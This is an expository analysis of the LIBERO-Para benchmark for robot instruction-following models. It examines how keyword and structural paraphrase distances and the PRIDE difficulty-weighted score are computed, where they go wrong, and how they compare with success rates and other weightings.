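The models' scores are within 1.6 points of one another on standard LIBERO but span 31 points on LIBERO-Para. The scores for π0.5 and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 are within 0.3 points of those Kim and colleagues published, so LIBERO-Para gives repeatable results.

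The same models rank first and last on both language tests, but the order between them differs, and the rank correlation is 0.60. Cosmos Policy beats GR00T-N1.7 by five points on LIBERO-Plus and loses to it by four on LIBERO-Para. Six models are too few to conclude much from the correlation, and the Cosmos Policy result is provisional because the run had not yet passed the benchmark's checks. But π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, which had both passed, also switch order between the tests, by margins of two to three points.

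LIBERO-Plus is also easier, by 13.5 points on average. This may be partly because it draws on all four LIBERO suites, including scenes where a model can infer the task from the layout.

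## Measuring how far a rewording is from the original

To give a robot more credit for handling an unfamiliar sentence, a tester must measure how far each rewording is from the original. The simplest method is to count shared words. *CoTinyVLA* (2026), which introduces a small VLA model, reports such counts for 800 rewordings of 40 robot instructions. On average, a rewording and its original share 44% of the words that appear in either one. But this method treats all new words alike. Replacing "stove" with "cooktop" in "turn on the stove" changes the count as much as replacing it with "bottle", although only "cooktop" names the right appliance.

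Kim and colleagues measure keyword similarity and structural similarity separately. Keyword similarity is high when the rewording keeps the original's content words or replaces them with closely related ones. Structural similarity is high when the two sentences have the same grammar. Both equal 1 for identical sentences, and subtracting each from 1 gives a keyword distance and a structural distance.

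### Words as vectors

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. A model learns these lists from large amounts of text, and words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar lists. A list of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a page, and two words are similar if their arrows point in nearly the same direction. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but their directions can be compared in the same way.

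Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows u and v agree in direction:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d) / (|u| × |v|)

Here d is the number of entries in each list, and |u| and |v| are the lengths of the arrows. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), both of length 5, the result is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. The result is 1 for arrows in the same direction, 0 for those at right angles, and −1 for those in opposite directions.

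Kim and colleagues get their embeddings by giving Sentence-BERT (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) one word at a time, although it is designed to turn whole sentences into vectors. In *LAG-XAI* (2026), a study of the geometry of paraphrases, each Sentence-BERT vector has 768 numbers.

A tester could also compare the vectors of whole sentences. Li and colleagues did this for the five sets of rewordings they wrote for the LIBERO tasks. The average cosine similarity to the original instruction was 0.95 in the closest set and still 0.81 in the most distant. *VWEN* (2026), which describes a model for paraphrasing Vietnamese, reports that the embedding model e5 gave genuine paraphrases similarities of 0.95 to 0.99, too high to distinguish them from near-duplicates. The narrow range isn't surprising, because a sentence embedding is supposed to represent meaning, which a rewording preserves.

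Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the meaning is the same and checking only how the key words changed. This approach suits robot instructions because most name an action and one or more objects, and those few words determine the task.

### Keyword similarity step by step

The calculation has four steps:

1. Remove the function words, such as "the", "on" and "could", from both sentences. This leaves n content words o₁ to oₙ in the original and m content words p₁ to pₘ in the rewording.
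2. Use Sentence-BERT to get an embedding e for each content word.
3. For each word in the original, find the most similar word in the rewording.
4. Average these n best similarities.

As a formula,

keyword similarity = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(e(oᵢ), e(pⱼ))

When "turn on the stove" is reworded as "turn on the range", the content words change from "turn" and "stove" to "turn" and "range". "Turn" matches itself with a similarity of 1, so if x is the best similarity for "stove", the keyword similarity is (1 + x) / 2. Kim and colleagues give a keyword distance of 0.34 for this pair, so the keyword similarity is 0.66 and x is 0.32.

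That score is low for two names for the same appliance, probably because "range" has many meanings. It can also refer to mountains, prices or the reach of a radio, and Sentence-BERT receives the word without any context to show that it means a cooker. Common words with several meanings may therefore get larger distances than rare words with only one.

"Is the range hot yet?" has a keyword distance of 0.70 because neither "turn" nor "stove" appears in it, and their best matches average 0.30.

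A keyword's best match may be its opposite rather than a synonym. "The storage unit's middle compartment is currently shut" is a hint to open the middle drawer of the cabinet, and its keyword distance is 0.41. "Middle" matches itself, so the other three keywords, "open", "drawer" and "cabinet", have an average best similarity of about 0.45. The closest word to "open" may well be "shut", because opposites often appear in similar sentences and so have similar embeddings.

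Averaging also gives each change less weight in a longer instruction. "Put the cheese spread in the vessel" renames both objects in "put the cream cheese in the bowl", but its keyword distance is 0.27, lower than the 0.34 for renaming the stove, because "put" and "cheese" remain and each adds a perfect match to an average of four words. Yet a robot can fail the task because it doesn't recognise a single object, however many of the other words it knows.

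### Added words cost nothing

The formula checks whether each word of the original has a match in the rewording, but not the reverse. "Carefully turn on the stove" contains both "turn" and "stove", so its keyword distance from "turn on the stove" is 0. If the roles were reversed, "carefully" would have no match, and the distance would be greater than 0.

Kim and colleagues defend this result by arguing that adding "carefully" leaves the core command intact. That is reasonable as a claim about meaning, but added words can still confuse a robot, as happened with SmolVLA when Ide and colleagues added two irrelevant adverbs.

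Adding words can lower the keyword distance but never raise it, even when the words introduce new actions, because each added word gives every original word one more possible match. "Find the cabinet, then proceed to open the middle drawer" has a keyword distance of 0.00 because it keeps all four content words of the original, and the added "find" and "proceed" do not count.

Removing function words can also remove the word that determines the task. "Turn on the stove" and "turn off the stove" both reduce to "turn" and "stove", so their keyword distance is 0. The published distance of 0.34 for "turn on the range" supports the reading that "on" is removed. If "on" counted as a third content word, the best similarity for "stove" would have to be about −0.02, which is implausible.

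LIBERO-Para excludes sentences like "turn off the stove" by checking the meaning beforehand. Someone who used keyword distance on unchecked sentences might treat an opposite command as a trivial rewording.

### Comparing the grammar of two sentences

A dependency tree shows which word in a sentence each word belongs to. The main verb is usually the root, and every other word attaches to the word it depends on. A program called a parser builds the tree automatically. For "turn on the stove", the tree should look like this:

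```
turn (root)
├── on (particle)
└── stove (object)
    └── the (determiner)
```

Paaßen (2018), in *Revisiting the tree edit distance and its backtracing*, defines tree edit distance as the minimum number of nodes that one must delete, insert or replace to turn one tree into another. Deleting a node attaches its children to its parent. Zhang and Shasha published an efficient algorithm for computing this distance in 1989.

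Kim and colleagues label the trees with parts of speech and grammatical relations instead of the words themselves. Replacing "stove" with "cooktop" should then need no edits, because both are nouns and both are the object of "turn". They divide the number of edits by the combined size of the two trees:

structural similarity = 1 − edits / (nodes in the original + nodes in the rewording)

"Could you turn on the stove" keeps the whole original tree and attaches two words, "could" and "you", to "turn", which takes two insertions. The trees have four and six nodes, so the structural distance is 2 / 10 = 0.20 and the similarity is 0.80.

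If the question mark counts as a node, there are three insertions and 11 nodes, and the distance rises to 3 / 11 = 0.27. The published values suggest that punctuation does count. "Is the range hot yet?" has a structural distance of 0.60, which equals 6 / 10. The original has four nodes, so the rewording must have six, one more than its five words. "Is the spread supposed to go in the container?" also fits its value, 9 / 17, only if the question mark is included. A robot that takes spoken instructions would never receive these marks.

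Dividing by the number of nodes does not make short and long sentences fully comparable. Adding "carefully" is one edit in any instruction, but it gives a distance of 1 / 9 = 0.11 for "turn on the stove" and 1 / 15 = 0.07 for "put the cream cheese in the bowl", which match the published values. Word overlap varies similarly in *CoTinyVLA*. Rewordings of "turn on the stove" share 39% of their words with the original, compared with 66% to 68% for the two longest instructions, whose many object names leave less room for change.

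If two trees have the same shape but every label differs, each node needs one replacement and the distance is only 0.5. Higher values require differences in shape as well as in labels, so a structural distance of 0.5 already means that the two sentences have very little grammar in common.

Unlike keyword distance, structural distance is the same in both directions, since an insertion one way is a deletion the other way. But it can also miss a change in meaning. "Turn off the stove" has the same tree as "turn on the stove" because "off" and "on" are both particles, so the structural distance between them is 0, as is the keyword distance.

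Other researchers have also combined a measure of meaning with tree edit distance. *A Quality-based Syntactic Template Retriever for Syntactically-controlled Paraphrase Generation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the cosine similarity of whole sentences for meaning. For grammar, it compares trees that group words into phrases instead of linking individual words, and cuts off every tree at a height of four. *VWEN* uses dependency trees and divides by tree size, much as Kim and colleagues do, and adds an edit distance over syllables. It converts both results into percentile ranks against a reference sample before averaging them, which puts them on the same scale. Keyword and structural distance, by contrast, can have quite different ranges.

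### How the distances vary by type

Kim and colleagues publish the average of each distance for all 43 cells of LIBERO-Para. The table shows the cells in which the object's name is either unchanged or replaced by a habitual synonym.

| Action wording | Keyword distance, same name | Keyword distance, synonym | Structural distance, same name | Structural distance, synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | – | 0.17 | – | 0.05 |
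| Added adverb | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Contextual synonym for the verb | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Habitual synonym for the verb | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Coordination | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Subordination | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Need statement | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| "Could you …?" | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Permission request | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
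| Question | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Hint | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Contextual and habitual synonyms for the object give keyword distances within 0.01 of each other and structural distances within 0.03, so neither measure separates the two kinds.

Kim and colleagues conclude that object wording drives keyword distance and action wording drives structural distance. The averages clearly support the second conclusion. Weighted by the number of sentences in each cell, structural distance averages about 0.10 when the action wording is unchanged or differs only by an adverb or a verb synonym, and about 0.35 for the other seven forms of action wording. Replacing the object's name barely affects structural distance.

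Keyword distance averages 0.10 when the object keeps its name and 0.32 when a synonym replaces it. But an object synonym on its own gives only 0.17 or 0.18, about the same as a verb synonym on its own. Averages of 0.41 to 0.45 occur only when an object synonym is combined with a verb synonym, a question or a hint. Keyword distance depends on how many content words change and by how much, regardless of whether they are nouns or verbs. Object synonyms have a larger overall effect because they add at least 0.17 whatever the action wording, while several action wordings leave the verb unchanged.

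In the table, sentences with an object synonym have an average keyword distance of 0.23 if they also have an added adverb and 0.17 if they don't. The adverb cannot cause this difference, because adding a word to a sentence cannot raise its keyword distance. The two groups must therefore contain different object changes, perhaps because sentences in one group rename two objects more often, or because the ten tasks appear in different proportions.

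Kim and colleagues describe structural distance as measuring how far a sentence departs from the imperative form on which VLA models mostly train, but the averages don't quite fit this description. Coordinated commands such as "Go to the stove and turn it on" are imperatives, yet they average 0.40, compared with 0.32 for hints, which are not commands at all, and 0.24 for requests that begin with "could you". Coordination scores highly because it often puts a new verb at the root of the syntax tree and moves the original command to a lower branch, whereas a hint can be a short statement with a fairly simple tree. Structural distance is better understood as the amount of grammatical rearrangement than as a measure of how direct the request is.

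### Why "turn on the range" scores too high

"Turn on the range" has the same grammar as "turn on the stove" and differs by only one noun. The labels in the tree do not include the words, so the structural distance should be 0, but Kim and colleagues report 0.38. Sentences of this type, which replace only the object with a habitual synonym, average 0.05.

A parser error is a likely cause. The words "turn on the range" could also mean to rotate while standing on the range, as in "turn on the spot". A parser that read the sentence this way would treat "on" as a preposition and attach "range" to it:

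```
turn (root)
└── on (preposition)
    └── range (object of the preposition)
        └── the (determiner)
```

Three edits turn the correct tree for the original into this one: deleting "on" as a particle, inserting "on" as a preposition above the noun, and changing the noun's relation from object of the verb to object of the preposition. With eight nodes in total, the distance is 3 / 8 = 0.375, which rounds to the published 0.38. This explanation is an inference, because Kim and colleagues do not name their parser. The parser could also have misread the original sentence instead of the rewording, which would give the same distance.

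"Put the cheese spread in the vessel" looks like a second case. "Cream cheese" and "cheese spread" are both pairs of nouns, so the tree should hardly change, but the published structural distance is 0.43, or six edits among 14 nodes. The parser may have read "spread" as a verb. Adding "carefully" to "open the middle drawer of the cabinet" should give 1 / 15, or 0.07, as it does for the cream cheese instruction of the same length, but the published figure is 0.05. This smaller discrepancy has no obvious explanation.

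Errors as large as the one for "range" cannot be very common among simple object synonyms. The average distance is 0.05 and distances are never negative, so at most about one sentence in seven can score 0.38 or more. Some of that average is probably legitimate, because a synonym can change the number of words, as when "storage unit" replaces "cabinet".

A large error still distorts the weight of an individual sentence. PRIDE's default weight counts the two distances equally, so "turn on the range" has a weight of 0.36 when it should have about 0.17. Such errors also affect later work that uses the benchmark's data. Arora and colleagues calculated their PRIDE score with the official script and the data supplied for each rewording. This keeps scores from different laboratories comparable, but they all contain the same errors. A tester could correct the known cases by setting the structural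 distance to 0 whenever a rewording only swaps one noun for another.

### Similar words and different objects

Two words can have similar embeddings and still refer to different things in a room. A cup, a plate and a bowl may be on the same table, and the words for them probably have similar embeddings because they occur in similar sentences. In their instructions for writing habitual synonyms, Kim and colleagues suggest "cup" as a replacement for "bowl", which works in the LIBERO-Goal scene only because the scene contains no cup.

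Keyword similarity does not depend on what else is in the scene, but whether a rewording is confusing does. For example, "dish" is a confusing name for a bowl only if there is a plate nearby. A measure suited to robots could compare the new word with the names of all the objects in the scene and increase the distance when the word fits another object equally well.

Changing one noun in an instruction can make a robot carry out a different task. Arora and colleagues' model, CoBoVLA, converts an instruction into six codes before it plans any movement. Five represent the goal and one represents the object to move. When rewordings of "put the bowl on top of the cabinet" used "sideboard" for "cabinet", the model interpreted 32 of 34 as "put the bowl on the plate". With "put the bowl on top of the sideboard", where only the noun differs, all five goal codes changed to those of the plate task, and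 the robot put the bowl on the plate.

"Situate the container on top of the storage unit" replaces the verb and both nouns of the same instruction. It got the correct codes, and the robot succeeded. Judged by keyword distance, it should have been the harder sentence. The example shows that the similarity of two words in one model's embeddings may be a poor guide to how another model interprets them. It doesn't show that Sentence-BERT would confuse a sideboard with a plate, because CoBoVLA uses its own text encoder instead. The robot models that Kim and colleagues tested also have their own language components, none of which is the model that supplied the distances.

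### Measuring words and order without a parser

Simpler measures use neither embeddings nor dependency trees. In *Towards Better Characterization of Paraphrases*, Liu and Soh (2022) proposed lexical deviation to measure changes in vocabulary and word position deviation to measure changes in structure. They wanted measures that needed no human annotation or heavy computation.

Lexical deviation is the share of words that the two sentences do not have in common:

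lexical deviation = 1 − (words in both sentences) / (words in either sentence)

Liu and Soh reduce each word to its dictionary form before counting, so "turned" and "turn" count as the same word. "Turn on the stove" and "turn on the range" share three of their five distinct words, so their lexical deviation is 0.40.

Word position deviation is the average change in position of the words that occur in both sentences. Positions run from 0 for the first word of a sentence to 1 for the last. When "turn on the stove" becomes "could you turn on the stove", "turn" moves from 0 to 0.4, "on" from 0.33 to 0.6, and "the" from 0.67 to 0.8, while "stove" stays at 1. The average change is 0.20, which by coincidence equals the structural distance without the question mark.

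The table compares the distances published by Kim and colleagues with the results of applying Liu and Soh's formulas to the same sentences.

| Rewording of "turn on the stove" | Keyword distance | Lexical deviation | Structural distance | Word position deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carefully turn on the stove | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Turn on the range | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| Is the range hot yet? | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

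For "turn on the range", word position deviation is correctly 0, because no shared word moves and the metric doesn't use a parser, so parsing errors can't affect it. It is less reliable for "Is the range hot yet?", which shares only the word "the" with the original, so the value of 0.42 reflects the movement of a single article. Many hints and questions with new object names would have the same problem. Structural distance suits them better because it compares both trees in full.

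Unlike keyword distance, lexical deviation counts added words, so adding "carefully" gives a score of 0.20. It also distinguishes "turn off the stove" from the original, with a score of 0.40, but "turn on the range" gets the same score, as would "turn on the bottle". Embeddings better capture how closely two different words are related, but their results depend on a particular model. For a short instruction, a tester could reasonably report both lexical deviation and keyword distance and look at the sentences on which they disagree.

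Liu and Soh also found that a large distance can be a sign of a bad rewording. They applied lexical deviation to the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, a collection of sentence pairs from news articles. Many of the pairs with the highest values were not paraphrases, even though human annotators had labelled them as such. In one pair, a stock rises $2.11 to close at $21.51 in one sentence, and shares in PG&E jump $1.63 to $21.03 in the other. Of the 3,900 pairs labelled as paraphrases, 3,016 (77%) contained at least one name or quantity that did not match. LIBERO-Para's sentences went through stricter checks, but when distance is used as a weight, errors in the most distant sentences affect the score most, so those sentences are worth rereading first.

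## Turning distance into a difficulty-weighted score

Weighting an episode requires a single number for the whole sentence, but keyword distance and structural distance each measure only one way a rewording differs from the original. Kim and colleagues combine the two into one distance and use it as the credit a robot receives for succeeding.

### One weight per sentence

The combined number is the paraphrase distance (PD):

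PD = 1 − [α × keyword similarity + (1 − α) × structural similarity]

Alpha (α) lies between 0 and 1 and sets the share of keyword similarity. Since each distance is one minus the corresponding similarity, the same formula can be written as

PD = α × keyword distance + (1 − α) × structural distance

The default is α = 0.5, which makes PD the plain average of the two distances. "Is the range hot yet?" has a keyword distance of 0.70 and a structural distance of 0.60, so its PD is 0.65. The table shows how the weights of four rewordings depend on α.

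| Rewording | α = 0 (grammar only) | α = 0.5 | α = 1 (keywords only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carefully turn on the stove | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Turn on the range | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Is the range hot yet? | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Find the cabinet, then proceed to open the middle drawer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Alpha matters most for sentences that change the grammar but keep the key words. The instruction about the cabinet has one of the larger weights at α = 0 but none at α = 1, where the score is the same whether or not the robot obeys it. Alpha also affects how unequal the weights are. "Is the range hot yet?" counts about five times as much as "carefully turn on the stove" at α = 0, when only grammar matters, and about 12 times as much at the default.

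By default, the formula counts the two distances equally, but structural distance has slightly more influence because it is larger on average. The published averages for LIBERO-Para's 43 cells imply a mean structural distance of about 0.26 and a mean keyword distance of about 0.21, so structural distance contributes about 55% of the total weight.

### From one episode to a benchmark score

PRIDE stands for "Paraphrase Robustness Index in Robotic Instructional DEviation". For a single episode i, the rule is

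PRIDEᵢ = PDᵢ if the robot succeeds, and 0 if it fails

A robot that hears "Is the range hot yet?" scores 0.65 if it turns on the stove and 0 if it doesn't. The name "PRIDE" can cause confusion because some of the tables and plots by Kim and colleagues also use it for PD itself. A PRIDE of 0.65 in one of those tables indicates a difficult sentence, while a PRIDE of 65 in a table of results indicates a fairly capable model.

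Kim and colleagues give this rule for one episode but no formula for combining episodes. Their published scores, which run from 32.0 to 69.2, can't be the average episode score multiplied by 100. No cell has an average PD above 0.42, so even a robot that never failed would score less than 42 by that method. Weighting the cell averages by the number of sentences in each gives an overall mean PD of about 0.24, which lowers the maximum score to about 24.

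The scores make sense if the tester divides by the credit that was available:

PRIDE = 100 × (y₁PD₁ + y₂PD₂ + … + yₙPDₙ) / (PD₁ + PD₂ + … + PDₙ)

Here yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, as in the success rate. Yin and Zhang give this formula as the official metric. Their run of VLA-Adapter had a success rate of 46.8% and a PRIDE of 36.7, close to the original 46.3% and 36.1, so the formula almost certainly matches the one used for the published scores. *Pi 0.5*, the page accompanying the released weights of π0.5 (expert-only), lists an implementation of PRIDE among the contents of the benchmark's public code. Arora and colleagues ran the official script on their own model and got 78.5, which would also be impossible without the division.

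Dividing by the total gives a robot that always succeeds a score of 100 and one that always fails a score of 0. Only the ratios between weights then matter, so if a different parser doubled every distance, no score would change. An unaltered instruction has a PD of 0, so adding the ten original sentences to the test would not change PRIDE.

For example, four rewordings might have weights of 0.05, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.50. These weights add up to 1, so PRIDE is 100 times the sum of the weights of the solved rewordings.

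| Weights of the solved rewordings | SR | PRIDE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.15 | 50 | 20 |
| 0.30 and 0.50 | 50 | 80 |
| 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30 | 75 | 50 |
| 0.50 only | 25 | 50 |

A robot that solves the two closest rewordings and a robot that solves the two most distant ones have the same success rate, but their PRIDE scores are 60 points apart. The last two rows show the opposite problem. One robot solves three of the four rewordings and the other solves one, but both have a PRIDE score of 50.

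### PRIDE as a success rate on another mix

PRIDE is the chance that the robot succeeds on a sentence picked at random, if a sentence with twice the PD is twice as likely to be picked. It is therefore an ordinary success rate on a test with a larger share of distant rewordings.

The cell averages and sentence counts that Kim and colleagues published are enough to work out roughly what that mix is for LIBERO-Para:

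| Action wording | Share of sentences (%) | Share of total PD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| Added adverb | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| Synonym for the verb | 18.4 | 15.6 |
| "Could you …?" | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| Subordination | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| Permission request | 9.3 | 10.4 |
| Need statement | 9.6 | 10.5 |
| Coordination | 9.7 | 11.6 |
| Hint | 9.3 | 13.1 |
| Question | 9.2 | 14.1 |

Difficulty weighting raises the share of questions and hints from 18% of the test to 27% and halves the share of added adverbs. On the object axis, it raises the share of sentences that replace a name with a synonym from 52% to 63%. For OpenVLA-OFT (goal), which does particularly badly with new names, that last shift alone lowers the expected score from 64.9 to 59.7. Its published PRIDE is 58.8.

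These changes are moderate. Hints don't dominate the PRIDE score on LIBERO-Para, and the score still depends on how many sentences the designers chose to write for each cell. But the weighting makes the score harder to inflate by adding easy sentences. Suppose a model scores 50 on both measures, and someone adds 1,000 sentences that differ from the originals only by an adverb. If the model passes them all, its success rate rises to about 60%, but its PRIDE score rises only to about 51.5, because the new sentences have an average weight of 0.03.

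### Why the two scores differ

The gap between PRIDE and the success rate depends on whether the robot's successes tend to fall on sentences with high or low weights. Covariance measures this tendency. Write wᵢ for the weight PDᵢ, and let a bar mark an average over all n episodes. The covariance of success and weight is the average of the products minus the product of the averages:

Cov(y, w) = mean(y × w) − ȳ × w̄

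Dividing the top and bottom of the PRIDE formula by n gives PRIDE = 100 × mean(y × w) / w̄. Replacing mean(y × w) with Cov(y, w) + ȳ × w̄, and noting that 100 × ȳ is the success rate, gives

PRIDE = SR + 100 × Cov(y, w) / w̄

When the robot solves only the two closest of the four rewordings, mean(y × w) is 0.05, ȳ is 0.5 and w̄ is 0.25. The covariance is 0.05 − 0.125 = −0.075. Dividing it by w̄ gives −0.30, or −30 points, so PRIDE is 50 − 30 = 20.

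The identity holds for any weighted average. *Learning 3D biophysical cell properties from 2D images and cell-population statistics* (2026) applies it to the volumes of biological cells. Four cells of 70, 80, 100 and 110 femtolitres have a mean volume of 90 femtolitres, but if the largest counts four times as much as each of the others, the weighted mean is 98.6.

PRIDE is therefore lower than the success rate only if the robot succeeds less often on more distant rewordings. If success is unrelated to distance, the two scores are equal, however often the robot fails. For example, a robot that drops things in one episode out of five, regardless of wording, scores 80 on both, because neither metric corrects for clumsiness.

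### Overestimation

Kim and colleagues express the gap as a share of the success rate and call it overestimation:

overestimation = (SR − PRIDE) / SR

They interpret a higher value as a sign that the model's successes are concentrated on easier rewordings. A little algebra shows exactly what it measures. PRIDE divided by SR is

(sum of y × w / sum of w) ÷ (sum of y / n)

Swapping the two denominators turns this into

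(sum of y × w / sum of y) ÷ (sum of w / n)

The first part is now the mean PD of the solved rewordings, and the second is the mean PD of all rewordings. So

overestimation = 1 − (mean PD of solved rewordings) / (mean PD of all rewordings)

In the four-sentence example, the two closest rewordings have a mean PD of 0.10 and all four have a mean of 0.25, so overestimation is 1 − 0.10/0.25 = 60% for the robot that solves the two closest. It is −60% for the robot that solves the two most distant. The largest overestimation that Kim and colleagues report is 22.0%, for VLA-Adapter. The whole set has a mean PD of about 0.24, so the rewordings that VLA-Adapter solves must have a mean of about 0.19.

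The success rate correctly measures how often the model succeeds on this set of sentences. Calling it an "overestimation" relative to PRIDE is justified only if the distance-weighted mix of sentences is the one that matters.

### How large the gap can be

Covariance equals the correlation r between success and weight, multiplied by both standard deviations. For scores of 0 and 1 with an average of p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean is their coefficient of variation, or CV. Substituting these into the identity gives

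PRIDE − SR = 100 × r × CV × √(p(1 − p))

Since r can't go below −1 or above 1, the gap in either direction is at most

100 × CV × √(p(1 − p))

The weights in the four-sentence example have a CV of 0.68, so at a success rate of 50% the limit is 33.9 points. The actual gap is 30 points. The limit still holds if a tester averages several runs of each sentence, so that y can be a fraction such as 0.6, because fractions vary less than zeros and ones with the same average.

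On LIBERO-Para, the differences between cells alone give a CV of about 0.40. The true figure must be higher, because sentences also differ within a cell ("turn on the range" has a PD of 0.36 in a cell that averages 0.11). Assuming a CV of 0.5, the limits would be:

| Success rate (%) | Largest possible gap (points) | Largest possible overestimation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 24.5 | 61 |
| 50 | 25.0 | 50 |
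| 75 | 21.7 | 29 |
| 90 | 15.0 | 17 |
| 98 | 7.0 | 7 |

When a model solves nearly every sentence, its PRIDE score can differ only slightly from its success rate, because the average difficulty of the sentences it solves is close to the average for the whole set.

The table also shows a problem with comparing overestimation between models. Suppose two models have success rates of 40% and 75%, and success is correlated with weight at r = −0.3 for both. Overestimation would be about 18% for the first and 9% for the second. The weaker model would appear twice as dependent on easy sentences, although success is just as closely related to distance in both models. It would be fairer to compare the correlations. A tester who knows the CV of the weights can recover each model's correlation from its two scores by dividing the gap between them by the limit.

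### How many sentences the score really uses

Unequal weights make an average less precise, since a few heavy sentences can dominate it. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula for the effective sample size expresses this loss as the number of equally weighted observations that would give the same precision:

n_eff = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²) = n / (1 + CV²)

The four sentences in the example are worth about 2.7 equally weighted ones. LIBERO-Para's 4,092 sentences are worth about 3,530 with a CV of 0.40 and about 3,270 with a CV of 0.5. The standard error rises only slightly, by 8% and 12% respectively. *Analyzing cellwise weighted data* (2022), a statistics paper on weighting individual entries in a data table, also uses the CV to describe how far weights are from constant, because weights have no fixed scale.

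These figures are only a rough guide. *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for reweighting biased samples, points out that Kish's formula assumes the weights are unrelated to the outcome. PRIDE differs from the success rate only when they are related. A standard error that allows for this uses each sentence's own result:

standard error = 100 × √(sum of wᵢ² × (yᵢ − P)²) / (sum of wᵢ)

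where P is PRIDE divided by 100. This version gives more room for error when the surprising results fall on heavy sentences.

Both formulas also assume that the sentences are independent, which is the more serious problem on LIBERO-Para. The rewordings come from only ten instructions, and many share the same new word. The "sideboard" errors that Arora and colleagues found in 32 sentences are therefore closer to one mistake than to 32. Yin and Zhang deal with this by resampling whole tasks when they calculate confidence intervals. This reflects the uncertainty better, although ten tasks are few to resample from. Kim and colleagues give no standard deviations for their five runs, so a difference of a point or two between published PRIDE scores is hard to interpret.

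### Hard successes and easy failures

"Is the spread supposed to go in the container?" and "Carefully put the cream cheese in the bowl" ask for the same task, but the first has a published weight of 0.56 and the second 0.03. One success on the question therefore counts as much as about 19 successes on the command (about 17 with unrounded weights).

Failing trivial rewordings lowers PRIDE by a correspondingly small amount. LIBERO-Para has 100 sentences that add an adverb to the action and change nothing else. A robot that failed all of them and passed everything else would have a success rate of 97.6% and a PRIDE of 99.7. If it instead failed only the 95 questions that rename the object with a habitual synonym, its success rate would be 97.7% and its PRIDE 95.9.

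The second robot is not obviously worse. Someone who says "carefully turn on the stove" can reasonably expect it to work, and a failure there suggests that the robot has memorised a sentence. This is why the collapse in SmolVLA's performance after the addition of two irrelevant adverbs is alarming. A person could also fail to take "Is the range hot yet?" as an order. On this view, failures on easy rewordings are the ones to worry about, and PRIDE gives them almost no weight.

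A tester who agrees could weight each sentence by its closeness to the original, 1 − PD, instead of its distance. In the four-sentence example, these weights are 0.95, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.50. The robot that solves the two closest rewordings now scores 60 and the one that solves the two most distant scores 40, so the order reverses. Both scores use the same distance measure, and no measurement of language can settle which score to use, because the choice depends on whether a test should mainly credit impressive successes or penalise embarrassing failures.

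The reply is that PRIDE was never supposed to stand alone. Kim and colleagues introduce it as a complement to the success rate, and on their project page they recommend that future benchmarks adopt such metrics "alongside SR". The pair does contain the missing information, at least on average. The closeness-weighted score follows directly from the other two:

closeness-weighted score = (SR − w̄ × PRIDE) / (1 − w̄)

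For VLA-Adapter, with a success rate of 46.3%, a PRIDE of 36.1 and a mean weight of about 0.24, it comes to 49.5. A PRIDE above the success rate is also a useful warning that failures are concentrated on the sentences closest to the original.

This reply only partly works. Imagine a robot that fails both the 100 adverb sentences and the 95 renamed questions. Its success rate is 95.2% and its PRIDE is 95.6, close to what it would score if it failed 5% of sentences at random. The easy failures pull PRIDE above the success rate, the hard ones pull it below, and the two effects nearly cancel. The breakdown by cell would reveal both problems, so a tester worried about easy failures should check it. Someone who ranks models by PRIDE alone doesn't have the safeguard at all.

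### Weights based on what users say

Someone deciding whether to put a robot in a kitchen may care about neither impressive successes nor embarrassing failures as such, and simply want to know how often it will do what people ask. That calls for weights based on how often users say each form:

expected success in use = u₁s₁ + u₂s₂ + … + u_K s_K

Here uₖ is the share of users' instructions that take form k, and sₖ is the robot's success rate on that form. To apply this to an existing test, the tester weights each sentence by its form's share in real use divided by that form's share in the test. Questions and hints make up 18% of LIBERO-Para. If they made up 5% of users' instructions, each one would get a weight of about 0.27, while a sentence whose form is as common in real use as in the test would get a weight of 1.

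Suppose that users choose the four rewordings in the example 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% of the time, from the closest to the most distant. All four kinds of weight then give different results for the same two robots:

| Weights | Robot that solves the two closest | Robot that solves the two most distant |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (SR) | 50 | 50 |
| Distance (PRIDE) | 20 | 80 |
| Closeness | 60 | 40 |
| Frequency of use | 85 | 15 |

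The invented frequencies are realistic only if people mostly stay close to the standard wording. If they do, weighting by use moves the score in the opposite direction from PRIDE. It would also give weight to the original instruction, which PRIDE leaves out and which people may well use more than any rewording. But people may not stay close to the standard wording. "Turn on the stove" is standard only because the designers of LIBERO chose it, and in a household that calls the appliance a cooker, the most common instruction would be a rewording.

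*Learning 3D biophysical cell properties* describes the general principle for cells: weighting a statistic is appropriate when the selected population is the one of interest, and otherwise it may change what the statistic estimates. For robots, the population of interest would be the instructions that real users give, and LIBERO-Para contains no data on those. A tester would have to collect that data, probably separately for each setting, since Ervin-Tripp found that people choose the form of a request according to rank and familiarity. A chef giving orders to a kitchen robot and a guest asking it for help would produce different values of u, and the robot's expected success rate could differ between them.

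## Does linguistic distance track difficulty?

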